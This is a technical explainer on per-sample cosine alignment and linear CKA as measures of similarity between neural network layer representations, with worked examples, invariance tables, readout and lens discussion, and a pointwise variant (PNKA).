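# Per-Sample Cosine Alignment and CKA as Diagnostics of Intermediate Neural Network Representations

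## The two measurements and what they are used to compare

Per-sample cosine alignment and centered kernel alignment (CKA) measure how similar two sets of neural network activations are. Researchers use them to study, for instance, how much each layer changes the data or whether further training has rearranged a layer's activations. Cosine alignment compares the two sets one input at a time, and is high if each input's vector points the same way in both. CKA compares the pattern of similarities among the inputs, so it is high if inputs that lie close together in one set also lie close together in the other. Each measure reaches 1 for a perfect match. But the same pair of layers can score 1 on CKA and 0 on cosine alignment, so readers can draw very different conclusions if a paper reports only one of them.

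### Layers, representations and the residual stream

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list it receives and passes it on, until the last layer produces a prediction. The list that a layer produces for one input is that layer's *representation* of the input. It is a vector whose length, called the layer's width, is the number of neurons in the layer.

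To study a layer as a whole, a researcher runs *n* inputs through the network and stacks the layer's vectors into a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025), a survey of similarity measures, uses this layout throughout. The order of the columns is arbitrary because ordinary training doesn't put the neurons in any particular order. Language models produce a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the researcher must either count each token as a sample or reduce each text to one vector, for example by keeping only the last token's.

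Many of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer layer does not replace the output of the layer before it. Each token has a running vector, the *residual stream*, and each layer computes an update from the current value of that vector and adds it on:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector entering layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is what the layer computes. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's original embedding (its vector before the first layer) and the outputs of all previous layers, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes. The stream has the same width at every depth, and what one layer adds stays in place unless a later layer removes it. This gives the coordinates at one depth some continuity with those at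 the next.

That continuity does not extend to a second model. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. If you rotate it, and rotate every weight matrix that interacts with it to match, the activations change but the model's behaviour does not. There is therefore no particular reason for two transformers trained from different random weights to end up with the same coordinates.

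### Four reference spaces

A similarity score needs a second set of vectors to compare the layer with. This is the *reference space*, and four choices are common.

The network's final layer is the natural reference for measuring how early a representation takes on its finished form. *When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied TabPFN-3, a transformer that predicts labels for the rows of a data table, on 272 classification datasets. It computed both measures between pairs of the model's 24 layers, including the last. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) had earlier made the same kind of comparison in six models for tabular data.

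A researcher can see what further training does to a network by saving a copy of its weights (a checkpoint) and later running the same inputs through the old and new versions. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) applies this design to networks that learn tasks one after another, where new tasks may disturb what the network learned from earlier ones.

The weights can also stay fixed while the inputs change. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) used CKA to measure how much simulated cloud and other corruptions change the representations of 16 image encoders, many trained on satellite and aerial images. It compared a layer's output on the corrupted images with the same layer's output on the clean versions.

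Finally, the reference can be another model. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tunes two copies of each pretrained language model (GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2) on a specific task, one with clean data and the other with data containing wrong labels, typing errors or bad grammar, and compares them layer by layer. Because the two copies start from the same pretrained weights, they are easier to compare than models with different random starting weights or different architectures.

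### Per-sample cosine alignment

Write $x_i$ for the vector that the layer produces for input $i$, and $y_i$ for the vector of the same input in the reference space. The per-sample cosine alignment is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(x_i, y_i) = \frac{x_i \cdot y_i}{\|x_i\|\,\|y_i\|}$$

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The vectors' lengths do not affect it. Most papers report the *mean cosine*, the average over all *n* inputs, although the individual values show which inputs' vectors differ in direction.

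Papers report several versions of the cosine measurement under nearly the same name. Balef and colleagues average the absolute value of the cosine, so a layer that reverses every vector scores 1 instead of the −1 it would get under the plain definition. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* uses a centred cosine, which removes any component shared by all the vectors before measuring the angle, and reports both the mean and the standard deviation. A large shared component raises the plain cosine for every pair of vectors, so values from two papers are comparable only if both used the same version.

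The formula has three requirements. Row $i$ must represent the same input in both matrices, or the angle is meaningless. The vectors must have equal width, or the inner product is undefined. The two spaces must also share a coordinate system, so that the fifth number in $x_i$ and the fifth number in $y_i$ refer to the same direction. Software will catch a mismatch in width, but it will still return a number if the coordinates don't match. The usual reference spaces vary considerably in how well they meet the last two requirements.

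| Reference space | What differs | Equal width | Shared coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer of the same transformer | depth | yes | partly, less so with distance |
| Earlier checkpoint | weights | yes | at first, then less as training goes on |
| Same layer on clean inputs | inputs | yes | yes |
| Model fine-tuned from the same base | weights | yes | inherited from the base |
| Model with a different random start | weights, perhaps architecture | not always | no |

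Some evidence supports the "partly" in the first row. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) compared the covariance matrices of the residual stream (which record the directions in which its vectors vary) across the layers of Pythia 12B, an open language model. The matrices grew steadily less alike as the number of layers between them increased, and they often changed sharply at the final layer. A low cosine with the final layer as the reference may therefore come partly from the change at that layer.

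For two unrelated models, the plain cosine between their representations is undefined if the widths differ and arbitrary if they match. A researcher who wants a sample-by-sample comparison has to fit a map between the spaces first. With equal widths, the map can be a rotation, as in the "aligned cosine similarity" that Klabunde and colleagues describe. With unequal widths, it has to be a trained projector, a matrix or small network that maps the vectors into a common space. ContraSim, another measure in their survey, trains such encoders on pairs of inputs that should or should not end up close together, then averages the cosines in the joint space. The score depends on the projector and its training data as well as on the two models. With few samples, a flexible projector can align spaces that have little in common.

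### Linear CKA

CKA comes from kernel methods, which learn from a table of pairwise similarities (a kernel matrix) instead of from the features. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) used it to find the kernel that best fits the training labels. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for neural networks because networks that start from different random weights can learn similar representations in different coordinates, and existing measures failed to match their layers.

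We avoid the coordinate problem by never multiplying a vector from one space by a vector from the other. Let $X$ be the layer's matrix and $Y$ the reference matrix, with the same *n* inputs in the same order. Their widths may differ.

The first step is to centre both by subtracting each column's mean over the dataset, so that each set of points has its mean at the origin. Cortes and colleagues show why this matters with an example in which half of the points are at (−1, 0) with label −1, half are at (1, 0) with label +1, and the kernel is the inner product plus 1. The points separate perfectly by label, but the added constant lowers the uncentred alignment between kernel and labels to about 0.71. With centring, the alignment is 1. On one of their benchmark datasets, centred alignment had a correlation of 0.95 with the accuracy of the kernels, compared with −0.45 for uncentred alignment.

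The next step is to form the *n*-by-*n* Gram matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. The entry $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of samples $i$ and $j$ after centring, so it is positive if they depart from the average in similar directions and negative if they depart in opposite ones.

Then multiply the tables entry by entry, add everything up, and divide by the size of each table:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F}$$

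The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is therefore the ordinary cosine between the two tables when each is written out as a single long vector. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) interprets it this way. So per-sample alignment is a cosine between vectors of activations, and CKA is a cosine between tables of similarities.

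A cosine can normally go down to −1, but CKA cannot go below 0. The sum in the numerator equals $\|Y^\top X\|_F^2$, a sum of squares. Rewriting the denominator in the same way gives an equivalent form that works from features instead of samples:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Each entry of $Y^\top X$ is proportional to the covariance, over the dataset, between one neuron from each representation. Computing linear CKA from this matrix gives the same value as computing it from the Gram matrices, often with far less computation. For 10,000 inputs and two layers of width 512, a Gram matrix has 100 million entries, while $Y^\top X$ has about 262,000.

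The Gram form shows why CKA is unaffected by rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling $X$. If $Q$ is an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection), then $(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$, so the Gram matrix and the score stay the same. Multiplying all of $X$ by a constant changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, which cancels. Stretching some directions more than others does change the score.

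Kornblith and colleagues chose this degree of tolerance deliberately. An older family of measures is based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the combinations of neurons in two networks that correlate best. Basic CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear transformation, including one that stretches some directions more than others. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure with this property cannot distinguish between full-rank representations when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, which is common in wide networks.

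"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" also reports a practical check using ten convolutional networks of ten layers each, trained from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. For every layer in one network, each measure was used to find the most similar layer in another, and the correct answer was the layer at the same position. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for the CCA measures.

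This large gap did not appear in transformers, where every measure performed passably and a non-linear version of CKA and one CCA measure did slightly better than the rest. The check also tests only whether CKA ranks layers correctly, so it does not establish what a single value such as 0.8 means.

### Four points and a quarter turn

An example small enough to work by hand shows how much the two scores can differ. Four inputs have the representations (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Rotating each by 90 degrees anticlockwise gives the reference representations (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 0).

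For the first input, the inner product is 1·0 + 0·1 = 0. The other three are also 0, because a quarter turn makes each vector perpendicular to the original. Every per-sample cosine is therefore 0, and so is the mean.

For CKA, both sets of points already have mean zero, so centring does nothing. In the original space each point has inner product 1 with itself, −1 with the point opposite and 0 with its two neighbours:

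$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The same is true after the turn, so $L = K$. The table has eight entries of size 1, so the numerator is 8. Each norm is $\sqrt{8}$, so the denominator is also 8 and CKA is 1. The feature form gives the same result. $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ both have 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so each has norm $\sqrt{8}$, and $Y^\top X$ has entries 0, −2, 2 and 0, whose squares sum to 8.

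A rotation is the clearest way to make the two scores diverge, but other changes can do so too, and some lower CKA while the cosine stays high.

### Readouts, probes and lenses

Suppose a later part of the network predicts from the first coordinate alone. On the original points it receives 1, 0, −1, 0. On the turned points it receives 0, −1, 0, 1, which is wrong for every input even though CKA is 1. A new decoder that reads the second coordinate would receive 1, 0, −1, 0 again. Whether the turn harms prediction therefore depends on the *readout*, which converts the representation into a prediction and can be either the model's own output head or a separately trained decoder. Gong and colleagues use both on TabPFN-3, because a bad result from the model's own decoder at an early layer could mean either that the information is missing or that the decoder does not fit that layer's representation.

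A *probe* is a small classifier trained on the representations from one layer of a frozen network to test what can be decoded from them. Most probes are linear, like those Lehmann and colleagues fit to their image encoders. High accuracy means that a simple map can extract the information, but not that the network uses it. Belrose and colleagues warn that probes can come to rely on features unrelated to the model's own performance.

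The *logit lens* needs no training. The output head of a language model normalises the last residual stream vector and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, which yields one score (a logit) for each item in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same head to an earlier layer:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

This treats the remaining layers as if they add nothing. It works reasonably well on GPT-2 but badly on several other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction at more than half of the layers was often the input token.

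The *tuned lens* adds a trained correction for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, and applies the unchanged head to $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$. The correction is trained to match the model's own final prediction rather than the true next word, so training does not reward it for learning more than the model has learned. On the models tested, the tuned lens gave much better predictions from intermediate layers than the logit lens did.

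The logit lens depends on coordinates just as cosine alignment does. If an intermediate layer holds the right information in a rotated form, its cosine with the final layer will be low and the model's own head will decode it incorrectly. A tuned lens can undo the rotation, and it can also undo an uneven stretch, which would lower the CKA score. In tabular models, Balef and colleagues found that decoders they trained separately for each layer predicted well from early layers where the original decoder did not.

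## What each measurement ignores, and how the two can disagree

If we know every change that each measure ignores, we can tell which differences a high score rules out and what may have caused a low one.

### Changes that leave each score the same

Take a layer's matrix $X$, rotate it, multiply everything by a positive constant $c$, and add the same vector $b$ to every row:

$$X' = cXQ + \mathbf{1}b^\top$$

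The CKA between $X'$ and any reference $Y$ is the same as the CKA between $X$ and $Y$. The rotation and the constant drop out of the Gram form of CKA. The offset has no effect either, because adding $b$ shifts each column's mean by the matching entry of $b$, and centring removes this shift. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves the rotation and scaling parts, and *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) covers the offset. Giving the reference its own rotation, constant and offset doesn't change the score either.

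Cosine alignment is invariant to far fewer transformations than CKA. If an operation on $x_i$ preserves its cosine with every possible reference vector, it must preserve the cosine with $x_i$ itself, which is 1. The new vector therefore points in the same direction as $x_i$, and only its length can differ. Each sample's length can change by a different factor without affecting cosine alignment, but CKA is not invariant to this rescaling.

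| Change made to one space only | CKA | Per-sample cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate, reflect or reorder the neurons | same | changes |
| Multiply every vector by the same positive number | same | same |
| Multiply every vector by −1 | same | changes sign |
| Add the same vector to every sample | same | changes |
| Rescale each sample's vector by its own positive factor | changes | same |
| Stretch some directions more than others | changes | changes |

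Per-sample cosine is *coordinate-bound*, meaning that it depends on how the two coordinate systems are oriented relative to each other. Its value changes when one of the two spaces rotates, but not when the same rotation is applied to both. CKA is *relational*, meaning that it uses only how the samples relate to one another within each space.

Neither kind of measure suits every comparison. Klabunde and colleagues argue that a measure should ignore exactly those changes that leave two representations equivalent for the purpose at hand. Rotation matters when the axes have fixed meanings, as in word embeddings with an axis that runs from "dark" to "bright", or in a classifier's outputs, where each column stands for a class. If a model confidently swaps two classes on every input, CKA would score its outputs as a perfect match with the original ones, because only two columns have been exchanged.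 *Optimal Transportation and Alignment Between Gaussian Measures* (2025) raises a similar objection to centring and normalisation, which discard the location and overall scale of the embeddings even when these are informative.

### When CKA equals 1

CKA is a cosine between two tables, so it reaches 1 only if one centred Gram matrix is a positive multiple of the other. A centred Gram matrix fixes the distance of every point from the mean and the angle between every pair of points. That determines the shape of the whole cloud and leaves only its orientation open. For two spaces of equal width, CKA is therefore 1 exactly when

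$$Y = cXQ + \mathbf{1}b^\top$$

for some positive $c$, orthogonal $Q$ and offset $b$. If the widths differ, the same holds after padding the narrower matrix with columns of zeros.

As CKA falls below 1, it quickly guarantees less about how well a linear map from the layer can fit the reference. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) bounds the share of the reference's variance that the best linear map can leave unexplained. For two spaces of equal width, with the reference's variance spread evenly over its dimensions, this bound becomes $2\sqrt{1-\mathrm{CKA}}$. A CKA of 0.99 then guarantees that a linear map explains at least 80% of the variance, while 0.9 guarantees only 37% and 0.75 or less guarantees nothing. These are worst cases, and actual fits can be much better.

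A layer that only rotates its input gets a perfect CKA score, so a perfect score between two points in a network does not mean that the layers between them do nothing. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) finds high CKA among the late layers of networks trained on selected subsets of data. It takes this as evidence that those layers refine the features little, but does not conclude that each layer copies the one before.

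### One matrix behind both scores

The two formulas look unrelated, but under one simplifying assumption both come from the same matrix. Suppose that both spaces have width $D$, that both are centred, and that every row has length 1. Let

$$M = X^\top Y, \qquad M_{ab} = \sum_i x_{ia}\,y_{ib}$$

The entry $M_{ab}$ measures how strongly coordinate $a$ of the layer varies with coordinate $b$ of the reference over the dataset. Because the rows have length 1, each cosine is just an inner product, and the mean cosine is

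$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i \cdot y_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_a x_{ia}\,y_{ia} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_a M_{aa} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(M)}{n}$$

The feature form of CKA uses the same matrix:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F} = \frac{\sum_{a,b} M_{ab}^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The trace sums only the diagonal entries, which pair coordinates with the same index. In a layer of width 768, that is 768 entries out of 589,824. The Frobenius norm uses all 589,824.

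Rotating the reference turns $M$ into $MQ$, which moves weight between the diagonal and the rest of the matrix but keeps the sum of the squared entries the same. In the quarter-turn example, all of the weight moved off the diagonal, so the trace was 0 while CKA was still 1. If every vector turns by 30 degrees, the mean cosine is 0.87, and at 60 degrees it is 0.5, but CKA is 1 in both cases. Reordering the neurons can also lower the trace without changing CKA. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) rejects the trace for comparing separate networks because the order of their neurons is arbitrary.

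The two formulas also treat signs differently. Positive and negative entries cancel in the trace, so the contributions of a coordinate that matches and an equally strong one that has reversed add up to zero. The norm squares the entries, so both coordinates count as strong relationships.

Since the diagonal is part of $M$, a high mean cosine does put a floor under CKA. The squared diagonal entries alone must sum to at least $\mathrm{tr}(M)^2/D$. If both spaces spread their variance evenly over all $D$ coordinates, each norm in the denominator equals $n/\sqrt{D}$, and it follows that

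$$\mathrm{CKA} \ge (\text{mean cosine})^2$$

A mean cosine of 0.9 then means that CKA must be at least 0.81. As the variance concentrates in a few directions, the denominator grows and this lower bound falls towards the squared mean cosine divided by $D$, which is practically zero in a wide layer. CKA places no such bound on the mean cosine, which can be anything from −1 to 1 even when CKA is 1.

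For centred vectors of equal length, a high cosine can occur with a very low CKA only if the variance is uneven. With raw activations, this disagreement can also arise because CKA centres the vectors first and the plain cosine does not.

### A shared offset raises the cosine

In an example with four samples, every vector in both spaces has a large first coordinate of 10. The samples differ along the second coordinate in the layer and along the third in the reference.

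| Sample | Layer | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 1, 0) | (10, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (10, 1, 0) | (10, 0, −1) |
| 3 | (10, −1, 0) | (10, 0, 1) |
| 4 | (10, −1, 0) | (10, 0, −1) |

For each sample the inner product is 100 and both vectors have length $\sqrt{101}$, so the cosine is 100/101, or 0.990.

Centring removes (10, 0, 0) from every vector. This leaves the values $s$ = (1, 1, −1, −1) in the layer's second coordinate and $t$ = (1, −1, 1, −1) in the reference's third. The only entry of $X^\top Y$ that could differ from zero is the sum of the products $st$, which is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so CKA is 0.

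CKA gives the better description here. Each value of $s$ occurs once with each value of $t$, so a sample's position in the layer does not help predict its position in the reference. The cosine of 0.990 comes entirely from the offset. Any layer vector paired with any reference vector, even one from a different sample, gives the same value. The score from shuffled pairs is a *null baseline*, the score that a measure gives to unrelated representations, and the real score does not exceed it. Subtracting the mean before taking the cosine would also have revealed the problem, because every centred cosine in this example is 0.

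Even a moderate offset can raise the cosine. With deviations of length 1 as above, an offset of 3 gives a cosine of 0.90 and an offset of 1 gives 0.50. Researchers call a network's tendency to give its representations a common direction *anisotropy*. When anisotropy is strong, a high cosine means little without a baseline to compare it with.

An offset in only one of the spaces has the opposite effect. For example, two identical sets of centred vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 1 and a CKA of 1. Adding the same offset to every vector in one set, with length 10 and at right angles to all the vectors, lowers the cosine to 0.10 but leaves CKA at 1. A low cosine with a high CKA can therefore come from a shift without any rotation.

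### Stretching one feature lowers CKA

The second example has no offset. The layer has 100 features with entries of 1 or −1. Each feature has mean zero over the dataset and is uncorrelated with the others, which is easy to arrange with 128 samples. The reference has the same features, except that one is multiplied by 10.

Every layer vector has 100 entries of size 1, so its length is 10. The matching reference vector has 99 entries of size 1 and one of size 10, which gives a squared length of 99 + 100 = 199. Their inner product is 99 + 10 = 109, and the cosine is the same for every sample:

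$$\frac{109}{10\sqrt{199}} = 0.77$$

For CKA, $X^\top X$ is $n$ times the identity matrix, with norm $10n$. $X^\top Y$ is diagonal, with one entry of $10n$ and 99 entries of $n$, so its squared norm is $199n^2$. $Y^\top Y$ has one entry of $100n$ and 99 of $n$, so its norm is $n\sqrt{10{,}099}$. This gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{199}{10\sqrt{10{,}099}} = 0.20$$

The gap is already large for more modest stretches:

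| Factor applied to one of the 100 features | Mean cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

CKA falls faster because it weights directions by their variance, and variance grows with the square of the stretch. Kornblith and colleagues make the weighting explicit. Let $u_X^i$ be the $i$-th principal component of $X$, written as a pattern of values over the samples, and let $\lambda_X^i$ be proportional to the variance it explains. Then

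$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_X^i\,\lambda_Y^j\,\langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

In the stretching example, the two spaces have the same patterns and differ only in their variances, so CKA reduces to the cosine between two lists of variances. The layer's list is a hundred 1s, and the reference's is one 100 followed by ninety-nine 1s. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) derives the extreme case, where a single component explains nearly all the variance in each space. CKA then becomes the squared cosine between those two components, and the other components barely affect it.

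With different samples, the same stretch can leave every cosine at exactly 1. Suppose the samples are 200 points, two on each of the 100 axes at +1 and −1. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 moves the two points on the first axis outwards along it and leaves the others in place. No vector changes direction, yet CKA is again 0.20.

Researchers disagree about whether stretching a feature should count as a difference. Multiplying a feature by 10 loses no information, since a linear decoder can divide it by 10 again. Raghu and colleagues, who introduced one of the CCA measures, therefore argued that a similarity measure should ignore any invertible linear map, because the next layer could reverse it without changing what the network does. Kornblith and colleagues reply that scale affects training. Gradient descent fits high-variance directions first, and when it stops early, the solution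 depends on how large each feature was. They also find that networks trained from different random starts develop similar large components, which suggests that the scale of a direction carries information. Their argument is strongest for a network that is still learning. The case for ignoring stretches is better when the question is what a decoder can extract from a finished network.

Yamins and Nayebi show how far CKA can fall with no change in function at all. Their two networks use the same two uncorrelated features. The first contains $m$ copies of feature 1 and one copy of feature 2, and the second contains one copy of feature 1 and $m$ copies of feature 2. The next layer divides its weights among the copies, so both networks compute exactly the same output. An invertible linear map connects the two representations, but their CKA is

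$$\frac{2m}{m^2+1}$$

which is 0.8 for two copies, 0.20 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred. The amount of duplication sets the score, and duplication has no effect on the output.

### Four patterns

The two scores can be high or low in any combination, and several different changes can produce each one.

| Pattern | Changes that produce it | What one may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | Little change; uniform rescaling; loss or reversal of a low-variance feature | The dominant directions and the main arrangement of samples have survived in the same coordinates |
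| CKA high, cosine low | Rotation, reflection or reordering; reversal of every vector; an offset in one space; too few samples for the width | The main arrangement of samples may have survived in other coordinates |
| Cosine high, CKA low | A shared offset; uneven stretching; separate changes in each vector's length | The vectors point roughly the same way, but differences between samples do not match or have different weights |
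| Both low | Rotation combined with uneven stretching; a non-linear change; loss or replacement of content | The spaces differ in both respects, with the cause and the fate of the information left open |

Neither score has a fixed threshold for "high" or "low", because both depend on the number of samples, the width of the layer and how the variance is spread.

High scores on both measurements suggest that most of a representation is intact, but they are weak evidence about its smaller parts. Deleting one of the 100 uncorrelated features in the earlier example leaves both the mean cosine and CKA at 0.995. If the label depended on that feature alone, no decoder could then recover the label. Reversing the feature's sign instead gives a mean cosine of 0.98 and a CKA of exactly 1, but a readout that relies on that feature now gets every input wrong.

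When the cosine is high and CKA is low, the first step is to subtract each space's mean and recompute the cosine. In the offset example, it drops from 0.990 to 0, so the samples' deviations from the mean were not aligned. In the stretching example, it stays at 0.77 because the features already had mean zero. Content is preserved in the stretching example, where the space still holds all 100 features, but not in the offset example, where the reference has lost the distinction that the layer makes between its samples.

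Both scores can be low whether all of the information is lost or none of it is. If we stretch one of the 100 features by a factor of 10 and then move every feature one column to the right, with the last column wrapping round to the first, all the diagonal entries of $X^\top Y$ are zero. The mean cosine is therefore 0, and CKA remains at 0.20. A linear decoder trained on the new space can still recover every feature exactly.

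### Why a high CKA with a low cosine is only a hypothesis about content

A high CKA with a low cosine most obviously suggests that the same content has moved to other coordinates, and some theory supports this reading. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that, for a random decoding target, the expected squared distance between the outputs of the best linear decoders in each space equals the squared distance between the suitably normalised kernel matrices. Chan and colleagues accordingly describe linear CKA as the average agreement between optimal linear readouts over a distribution of tasks. If CKA is high, decoders fitted separately to each space should mostly agree, even when the vectors point in different directions.

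That average can hide the one task of interest, as the deleted feature shows. The high CKA may also be an artefact of the sample size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proves that with a fixed number of samples, increasing the width drives the estimated CKA towards 1 whatever the true alignment. In a very wide space, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so every Gram matrix is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and any two of them match. For independent Gaussian vectors, the expected CKA is roughly $D/(D+n)$, where $D$ is the number of neurons and $n$ the number of inputs. With 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, two sets of noise score about 0.91 on CKA and close to 0 on the mean cosine, which is the same pattern a rotation would give.

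Even when the content is present, the rest of the network may be unable to use it. Chan and colleagues analyze this for a linear readout with weights $w$. If an invertible matrix $A$ changes the representation from $X$ to $XA$, the old readout predicts $XAw$ instead of $Xw$. The two predictions agree on every possible input only if $Aw = w$. A general rotation does not meet this condition, but a rotation that acts only on directions perpendicular to $w$ does, and it can lower the cosine a great deal without affecting the prediction.

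Whether information has survived therefore depends on which decoders count. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, build this into their definition. For a family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, the *usable information* that a representation $Z$ holds about a target $T$ is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid Z)$$

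where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid Z)$ is the lowest prediction loss that any member of the family can reach given $Z$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest it can reach without $Z$. If the family contains only the model's own output head, a rotation can remove all the usable information. If it contains every linear decoder, a rotation removes none.

A readout test makes that choice explicit. It compares two readouts of the same kind on inputs that neither has seen. One works on the reference space and is applied to the layer unchanged, while the other is newly trained on the layer.

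If the old readout fails and the new one succeeds, the layer holds information about the target in a form the old readout cannot use. The coordinate hypothesis predicts this result, but the new readout might be using different evidence for the same label. A stricter test fits a rotation and an offset between the two spaces without labels, then applies the old readout to the transformed vectors. If the old readout now succeeds, that is much stronger evidence that the layer holds the same content in different coordinates.

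If both readouts fail, the information is either gone or in a form this kind of decoder cannot extract, and the high CKA must have come from variation unrelated to the target. If the old readout still works, the low cosine reflects changes that the readout ignores, such as an offset or a rotation among directions it gives no weight.

Showing that two representations hold the same content requires a good map in each direction. Almudévar and Ortega show that a good map from one representation to another establishes only that the first contains the information needed to produce the second. For example, a map can delete one of the 100 features, but no map can restore it from the remaining 99.

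## Neighbourhood, rotation and learned-map measures that explain a disagreement

Per-sample cosine and CKA differ in two ways. Cosine compares each sample's two vectors separately, while CKA compares the representations across the whole dataset. Cosine also depends on the coordinates of the vectors, while CKA depends on how similar the samples are to one another within each representation. Either difference could explain a disagreement between the scores. Other measures change only one of these properties, so they can be used to tell which difference is responsible.

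| | One score per sample | One score for the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-bound | Per-sample cosine | Mean cosine |
| Relational | PNKA; one sample's neighbour overlap; cosine after a fitted rotation | CKA; CKNNA; mean neighbour overlap; orthogonal Procrustes |

If the mean cosine is low but a relational per-sample score is high for nearly every sample, the disagreement between cosine and CKA comes from a difference in coordinates. If the relational scores are high for most samples and low for a few, CKA has averaged over a change that affects only part of the dataset. Both comparisons assume that the vectors are centred for every measure, because a difference in centring could also explain the disagreement.

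*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, follows the more usual practice of grouping them by method, such as aligning the two spaces, comparing tables of pairwise similarities or comparing nearest neighbours. The relational row includes measures from all three of these groups because rotating one space does not change their values.

### The mean cosine is a dataset-level number

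Suppose 100 samples sit at four points, 25 each at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). In the reference space, one sample has moved from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the other 99 have not moved. The moved sample has a cosine of 0 and the rest have a cosine of 1, so the mean is 0.99. If all 100 samples instead rotate by 8.1 degrees, each has a cosine of 0.99, so the mean is again 0.99.

| | One sample moves | All samples rotate by 8.1° |
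|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Lowest per-sample cosine | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| CKA | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Lowest PNKA | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The mean per-sample cosine cannot distinguish a large change in one sample from small changes in a hundred, and CKA barely can. The lowest per-sample scores show which has happened, so a paper that reports only the mean leaves out the most useful part of the measurement.

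### Pointwise Normalized Kernel Alignment

Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity*, introduce Pointwise Normalized Kernel Alignment (PNKA), a version of CKA for single samples. Row $i$ of the Gram matrix $K$ lists the inner products of sample $i$ with every sample in the layer, and row $i$ of $L$ does the same for the reference. PNKA is the cosine between these two rows:

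$$\mathrm{PNKA}_i = \frac{\sum_j K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_j K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j L_{ij}^2}}$$

A high value means that sample $i$ is similar to the same samples, and dissimilar to the same samples, in both spaces. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either space does not change the value, for the same reason as with CKA.

Writing $K_i$ and $L_i$ for the rows, we can recover CKA as a weighted sum of the individual scores:

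$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{PNKA}_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\|K_i\|\,\|L_i\|}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F}$$

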